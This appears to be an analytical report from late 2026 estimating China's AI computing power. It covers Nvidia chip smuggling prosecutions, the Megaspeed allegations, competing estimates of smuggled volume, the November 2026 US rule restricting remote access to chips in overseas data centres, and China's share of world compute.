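Counts that include only chips identified in documents are very small. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities paid, that is around 450 chips. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the total. They are more informative about the buyers, most of which had ties to the Chinese government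 and defence industry.

National trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips at around $31,000 each, the average value in the largest American court case. Such gaps can also arise without smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a Malaysian server that reached China through Singapore could appear only in China's figures. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but the figures alone can't confirm it.

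### The desert data centres and DeepSeek

Planning documents may list far more restricted chips than China has. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres, mostly in the deserts of Xinjiang and Qinghai. These documents show that the companies wanted the chips and expected to get them, and perhaps that local officials saw nothing wrong with the plan, but not that anyone had the chips. Former American officials told Bloomberg they thought there were about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China.

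The reports about DeepSeek are about chips it allegedly has, but outsiders cannot check them. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Nvidia said that it had seen nothing to substantiate the report and that such smuggling seemed "farfetched", but that it would pursue any tip. If DeepSeek had 5,000 B200s, they would have the processing speed of about 11,500 H100s. That would be less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for the country, but a large addition for a company that had reportedly trained an earlier model on a few thousand H800s.

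### The American prosecutions

Court cases give the most detailed figures. In the table, the chip counts and conversions come from Epoch AI and the dollar values from the Justice Department:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 | 1,776 | at least $160 million, including attempts |
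| ALX Solutions, California | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | tens of millions of dollars |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 | 126 | $3.9 million in payments |

The Supermicro case is much larger than the others put together. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, along with an employee and an outside broker. They allege that the three conspired to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Liaw and the broker pleaded not guilty in April, but the broker signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*).

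The headline value may include servers that never reached China. The March indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there, all in April and May 2025, or about 16,000 chips at the case's average price. It also alleges that the intermediary sent most of its servers on to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. Similarly, the 1,776 chips in Hao Global's case are only those believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. At about $25,000 each, they would be worth $44 million, roughly a quarter of the value of what the company allegedly exported or tried to export.

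Other countries have brought cases too. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, which the authorities suspected had been diverted.

### Megaspeed

The second-largest set of allegations concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Bloomberg and *The New York Times* have called the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found only about 86,000. Most of the missing 50,000 appear to be Blackwell chips, so Epoch AI estimates that together they have as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s.

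Chips missing from an inventory may not be in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went there. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but gave no number. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays further findings by Bloomberg that weaken this explanation. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. These imports suggest that Nvidia could not fully control who received its chips, though they do not show where the chips went next.

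Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, to the Supermicro case. They allege that he financed server purchases and helped arrange shipments to China on Megaspeed's behalf, and that he owns another company that makes components for missile and radar systems. They also allege that Liaw had more than 1,000 servers sent to Megaspeed. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate in April. If each server held eight chips, about 8,000 of the 130,000 chips in the two cases could be counted twice.

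Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims, and prosecutors have not charged her. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation, and Jensen Huang then resigned briefly that November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that, on his return, President Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. Trump also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

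On 1 December, Huang told two House committees in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But his statement for the Senate two days later described only what he had believed at the time, as Hanson (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*. At the Senate hearing, he publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had long disputed that such smuggling happens, and his admission largely settles the question. It does not establish how many chips are smuggled or confirm the reports about DeepSeek.

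### From cases to a total

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the first detailed estimate, using a model that appears in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They extrapolated from known cases and estimated that a median of about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers reported implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

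Epoch AI approached the total from two directions. It first added up all the diversion cases that it could find from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that. It then reduced the figure for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it for smuggling that nobody detected. A simplified version of the calculation is

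smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of the alleged compute, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, reached China, and investigators and journalists detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000. At a detection rate of 80%, the total would be 176,000, and at 10% it would be 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the unknown detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. The model's central detection rate of about 25% is based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is unclear how well those apply to chips.

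The second calculation starts from the number of sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers obtained without going through these sellers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

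A third estimate comes from Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

| | Chips, 2024 | Chips through 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

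The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria projected from the CNAS figure for 2024, and most of the assumptions in Epoch AI's seller model come from CNAS. Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Epoch AI's combined range is also probably too narrow. Averaging the results of its two methods cancels out some of the error if the methods err in different ways, but both rely on several of the same press reports. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, yet its 90% range starts slightly below that and its diversion estimate starts at 180,000. A total in the hundreds of thousands fits the evidence best. The much lower figure that officials gave Bloomberg in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the later court cases, unless prosecutors have greatly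 overstated how many chips arrived.

### What smuggling costs the buyer

Smuggled chips usually cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In one deal from 2024, a buyer paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. In another, about 2,000 chips cost $103 million. A given budget therefore buys perhaps half to two-thirds as much computing power as it would in the United States. Even so, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

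Buyers of smuggled chips also lose the manufacturer's support. Nvidia says it services only authorised products and has called data centres built from smuggled ones a losing proposition, though it has an interest in saying so. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's restricted chips, one of them up to 500 a month. These firms can replace some of that support by fixing broken boards, but a developer running thousands of chips also needs help with networking and software faults that stop an entire training job.

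Some smuggled orders are also too small for large-scale training. One seller told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough to serve a model to users but only 2% to 3% of a 10,000-chip training cluster. A developer could combine several purchases, but mixing chip types and connecting them with slow links would waste some of their speed. Larger deals also happen. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of contracts and company documents from the three months after Washington tightened controls in 2025. The newspaper found $1 billion worth of chips, including B200s, on the black market. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 24,000 chips but warns that some may also be part of the Supermicro case.

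### What enforcement can change

Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so enforcement has to stop them before they arrive. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). Their value equals 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. A large prosecution could reduce smuggling far more if a few organisations handle most of the trade, as the known cases suggest. But large operations are easier to detect, so the known cases may overstate their share. If most chips move through many small sellers, closing one channel would change little.

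BIS has had few resources to combat chip smuggling. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement was $55 million. CNAS supported the White House's request to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers and a duty to notify BIS when restricted chips change hands.

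CNAS also wanted chip designers to add software with which owners could prove that their chips are not in China. The Chip Security Act, which is in the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act, would make location verification compulsory. As its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, it would:

- give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on restricted chips before export;
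- oblige exporters to report credible evidence that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or shows signs of tampering;
- have the Commerce and Defense departments study further security features, which Commerce could later make compulsory.

Such a law would give BIS a direct count of exported chips whose owners cannot show where they are, which no current estimate has. It would not recover those chips, and the export requirement would not apply to the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China. It could also reduce legal sales, because Beijing has complained about the H20's security.

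## Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use AI chips without bringing them into China by renting them over a network from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI compute from data centres abroad, according to Kok and colleagues. Until November 2026 American law allowed such rentals even for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot sell in China. The United States now requires a licence for most large rentals outside its borders. How much this reduces China's supply of computing power depends on how many licences BIS grants and whether it can find out who is using the chips.

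### Why renting was legal

American export controls apply when hardware, software or technical information leaves the country or changes hands abroad. A developer in Beijing who rents a processor in Malaysia sends it data and programs and receives the results, but the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and confirmed that position in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS took a similar view of software. A foreign customer could run a program on an American server without an export taking place, provided the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

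BIS kept to this position when it introduced the chip controls in 2022. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, BIS could have granted export licences on the condition that foreign data centres turn away Chinese customers, but it had historically not used that power. For exports to Malaysia and Singapore, it would first have had to introduce a licence requirement. BIS had even less control over data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign.

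### The guidance of May 2026

BIS treated owning chips abroad differently from renting them. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could not buy Blackwell chips for a Malaysian data centre without one, but an American or Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance.

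Exporters became unsure whether the requirement for subsidiaries still applied, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule and then decided not to enforce that rule. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the agency was still enforcing the older requirement, but allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that some companies may have broken the rules by accident by overestimating what the pause covered. The guidance added no new restriction, and Chinese companies could still rent from owners based elsewhere.

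### ByteDance and the data centres of South-East Asia

The known rentals include chips much better than any that Chinese companies can legally import. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The following month Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan also mentions at least eleven organisations linked to the Chinese state that sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

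ByteDance probably rents more computing power than any other Chinese company. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described it as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. The two companies' biggest joint cluster, in South-East Asia, could eventually have the processing speed of about 600,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names a cluster they share in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, as the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute. ByteDance also works with Aolani Cloud, a smaller provider.

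ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained their newest language models in the region. The constant exchange of data during training takes place between chips inside the data centre, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use overseas chips for large-scale training, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad, which a reader raised in a comment on the article, are a more plausible obstacle.

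According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. The predictable income from these contracts helps data-centre builders borrow money for chips. The new rule therefore affects banks' and operators' plans for the early 2030s.

### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

Cloud providers do not publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, therefore calculated a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King started from everything that could be for rent:

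- Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025.
- Without sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, about 16 million remain.
- American AI laboratories use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million.
- After a closer look at buyers that the sales data do not name, King arrives at about 9 million.

Chinese companies could reach the upper bound only by renting all the world's commercial capacity that American laboratories have not taken. King considers a figure near 670,000 likely if the press reports are accurate. The range is wide mainly because outsiders know little about the cloud providers' customers.

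ChinaTalk instead ran a simulation that assigned a range to each known project and added an allowance for undiscovered rentals. The median is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Both this estimate and King's lower figure rely on press reports about Chinese companies' rentals, so the simulation does not independently confirm King's figure. Both estimates could be too high if Oracle and ByteDance build less than they plan.

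Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese firms would have access to about one million H100-equivalents through overseas data centres at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The increase of 1.8 million is about twice the computing power of all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A rule that stopped new rentals could therefore deprive Chinese companies of more computing power than Huawei can currently produce in a year, even if every existing rental continued.

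### When a data centre needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which agencies can put into force before collecting public comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice.

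The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

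BIS still does not classify renting chips as an export. It instead restricts what buyers do with the chips, which is known as an end-use control. Anyone who exports advanced chips, ships them between foreign countries or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in places under an American arms embargo, such as China and Hong Kong.

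Computing power is significant if it exceeds an aggregate TPP, the measure of processing performance in the chip rules, of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

At eight chips per server, the threshold equals 95 servers of H100s or about 42 of B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the threshold if they were B200s. The threshold is small compared with the cap in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each middle-tier country import chips with a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equated that cap with roughly 50,000 H100s.

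A Chinese company can still do useful work below the threshold, such as adapting an existing model or running one for customers, but it could hardly train one of the largest models. At peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting one cluster among several buildings. The method of adding up customers also matters, because ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, although none would alone. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments, and suggests that operators consider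 keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

The headquarters test for rentals is the same as for chip purchases. ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. The rule also covers indirect access, such as capacity that a Chinese company obtains through a reseller.

The exporter's obligation depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. Under American export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores warning signs. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The obligation continues after delivery, so a data centre that buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to Tencent needs a licence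 for the change of use. Putting the chips into foreign-made servers does not remove them from the rule, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

BIS reviews applications case by case, and it has exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of a shop or social network see next. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on recommendations. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, so BIS would need a way to check what ByteDance does with them.

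### Existing rentals and the five countries

Data centres that were already providing more than the permitted amount when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is more serious for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips than for one that already has all the chips it needs.

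BIS also commented on whether past rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those comments significant but contestable. Operators who rented to Chinese companies before November 2026 can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

A second new requirement is a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions.

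The examples below show how the requirements fit together:

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A ByteDance subsidiary buys 100 H100s for a data centre in Singapore | Yes, as since November 2023 |
| A Japanese company imports 5,000 B200s to rent to Tencent | Yes, under the end-use control |
| A Japanese company imports 200 B200s to rent to one Chinese start-up, its only Chinese customer | No, because the total is below the threshold |
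| A Malaysian company imports 5,000 B200s for local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American company installs 5,000 B200s in Malaysia for European customers | No, but the exporter must report it |
| An American company installs 5,000 B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance's language models | Yes, under the end-use control |
| An American company rents 5,000 B200s in Texas to ByteDance | No |

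### The first effects

The rule disrupted deliveries within a week. On 26 November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The *Financial Times*'s sources did not know whether the halt would end once the companies had worked out how to comply, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one executive told the *Financial Times* there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

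Kok and colleagues report that bankers also reacted, pausing work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The loan would buy around 15,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average value in the Supermicro smuggling case.

Both the halted servers and the loan concern future capacity. During the 90-day period, Chinese companies could keep using the chips they were already renting, so the rule probably took little computing power from them in its first weeks. Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot have warned of larger effects later. Nvidia stopped shipments by country rather than by customer, so many of the buyers waiting for servers presumably have nothing to do with China.

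### Arguments over the restriction

Supporters of a ban on renting consider it inconsistent to ban a chip's sale but allow its rental, because a rented chip is just as useful for training a model. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Supporters also expect a ban to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations, because Chinese companies that cannot rent Blackwells have a greater need for the H200s that the United States is willing to license. That advantage is smaller while Beijing keeps most H200s out of the mainland.

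In May 2026, Tan doubted that individual rentals were large enough to matter, and described INF Tech's 2,300 chips as orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. They are too few for the largest models, but a company can do more with them than this description suggests. If they are B200s, together they are about as fast as 5,200 H100s, and faster than the few thousand H800s on which DeepSeek reportedly trained an earlier model. ByteDance's planned capacity is far larger than INF Tech's.

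Another objection is that the United States could have saved the restriction until Chinese AI became more threatening, and that by using it now it may have given up future leverage for a modest gain. Case-by-case licensing weakens this objection somewhat, because BIS can approve more or fewer rentals as relations change. But every refusal gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic chips.

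China could also retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. It did so in 2025 after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and both governments then suspended their measures. China still has this leverage because it makes 93% of the world's magnets.

The host countries lose business. American cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Tan expected these countries to resent American control over data centres on their soil. Because the rule exempts American companies, a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can install without one. Chinese suppliers have very few advanced chips to export, so operators are unlikely to switch to Chinese chips on a large scale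 soon, although some analysts think such burdens will push them to do so.

Washington may also lose information about Chinese AI development. Cloud providers generally do not monitor what their customers compute, but they technically can, and American intelligence agencies can legally collect data from American providers about foreigners abroad. Tan leaves open how valuable this information is.

### How well BIS can enforce the rule

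Large rentals are easier to control than smuggled chips. Tens of thousands of processors in one place need a power supply, a building and a well-known supplier. The biggest known cluster involves Oracle, an American company with strong reasons to avoid a violation. If a few such projects account for most of the rented compute, BIS can control much of it by dealing with a handful of companies.

Small and disguised rentals are harder to find. A Chinese customer can rent through a shell company, conceal its location with a virtual private network, or divide its work among unrelated providers. Ten rentals of 700 H100s each would give it 7,000 chips without any provider exceeding the threshold, provided none had other Chinese customers. The customer could use these chips to run finished models for millions of people, since each server can answer requests on its own. It would struggle to combine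 them for one large training run, which requires fast links between all the chips. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

Cloud providers will have to do much of the checking. Tan notes that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS already stretched by its work on hardware exports. Providers will have to establish who ultimately owns each large customer and, where the recommender exemption applies, what the customer is running. These checks cost money, and providers that apply them strictly may lose customers to less strict competitors.

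### American data centres and the Remote Access Security Act

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, as the Texas example above shows. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. Little public information exists on how much they already do so. They have probably preferred other countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily on American soil, but that preference may weaken if the alternatives disappear.

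The Remote Access Security Act, which Lawler sponsors, would give BIS authority over both. It would add remote access to the legal definition of an export, so BIS could require licences for cloud services themselves and punish providers that break the rules, wherever their data centres are. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026. The act is not among the three chip bills reported to be in the negotiated defence bill of 8 December 2026.

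BIS may also revise the November rule. Companies and governments can submit comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing rentals need a licence.

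## How much compute China has

At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, they could use about 2.8 million, or 14%. The Chinese government's figure, 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, probably equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents inside the country, but it is unclear exactly what officials count.

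### Chips that Chinese companies own

The figure of just over 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold and divided them among the buyers. It assigned China the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, 10% to 20% of the A100s Nvidia sold before the controls, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 at about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's chips make up most of the rest of China's total.

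China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen, while the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total of roughly 20 million.

The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and those made by China's smaller chip designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million chips sold by the smaller designers, with the combined processing speed of about 204,000 H100s, or 1% of the world total. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or another 3%. Adding both to the 5% brings China's total to about two million H100-equivalents, or nearly 10% of the world total.

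### Every route added up

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria published a broader count in spring 2026, which also includes rented chips:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
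| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria's total of 2.8 million, including rentals, is about a seventh of Epoch AI's figure of 20 million for the world, though he calls it about an eighth. Without rentals, his total is 1.8 million, or 9%.

The range for the total is probably too wide. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the published range. The true total would reach either end of that range only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. Some of the errors probably offset each other, since a company that can rent Blackwells abroad has less reason to buy smuggled ones. Zakaria also does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

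### A check from the demand side

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, tried to calculate the total from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that answering all requests would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Business customers account for the largest share, about 50,000, while 300 million casual users sending a few short queries a day would need only about 1,000.

Chips that serve users are idle at night and between requests, so Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time, which raises the number to 431,000. For training, he estimated that Chinese developers use 298 million H100-hours a year. He assumed that each training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, so this takes another 128,000. Together they make about 558,000. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation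 or held in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

Zakaria and Corvino compared results only after finishing, but their agreement only weakly supports Zakaria's count. Corvino's 20% is based on conversations and on figures other people have proposed. At 10% his result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

Zakaria also seems to allow for idle chips twice. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, he should divide only the number of working chips by it. There are 237,000 of these for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training, which would give a total of about 1.4 million. The 20% assumption also fits rented chips poorly, since companies have little reason to pay for chips they leave idle, and rentals make up more than a third of his total.

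### Why the published shares differ

| Chinese share | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Chips from five large makers that Chinese companies own, without smuggling |
| About 10% | Since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, from customs records and Chinese production data |
| About 14% | End of 2025 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, and chips rented abroad |
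| About 15% | 2025 | Known computing clusters only |

The lowest share is the right one for comparing what companies own. An Oracle chip in Malaysia counts as American in that figure, even if ByteDance is using it. The 14% share is better for judging what Chinese developers can do, but the rented chips then need to be subtracted from the American total.

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of China's share of computing power, 10% based on customs records, is close to the share for all chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. Customs records may capture some smuggling, as the Malaysian trade figures suggest. Measured by number of chips instead of processing speed, China's share is about 18%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. The two percentages imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

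The older figure, 15%, comes from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which covered only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treated the Chinese entries as lower bounds because public information about the country's data centres is limited. Such a partial list can overstate or understate a country's share. If China really had 5% of the world's compute, the list would show 15% if it included Chinese clusters at a little over three times the rate of others. China's true share at the time may also have been higher than 15%. Sources also quote the list differently. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an American lead of about five to one, while the website *US vs China* gives 850,000 H100-equivalents for the US and 110,000 for China in March 2025, a lead of nearly eight to one.

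All these shares measure processing speed, which makes China's stock look small. The H20s and Ascends in ChinaTalk's count have the processing speed of about 925,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 2.7 million H100s. China therefore probably has a larger share of the world's memory bandwidth than of its processing speed, but calculating how much larger would require converting other countries' chips in the same way.

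### How the total changed in 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, not counting rentals, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, and at about 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, the forecast comes to roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. He expected legally imported H200s to provide 60% of this computing power and Ascend chips made in China to provide 25%. The remaining 15% would come from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories had made illegally.

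His forecast of the total may prove too low, and he was wrong about where the chips would come from. The 60% he expected from H200s would be about 480,000 chips, but Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland. The 25% he expected from Huawei's Ascends would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 in the year.

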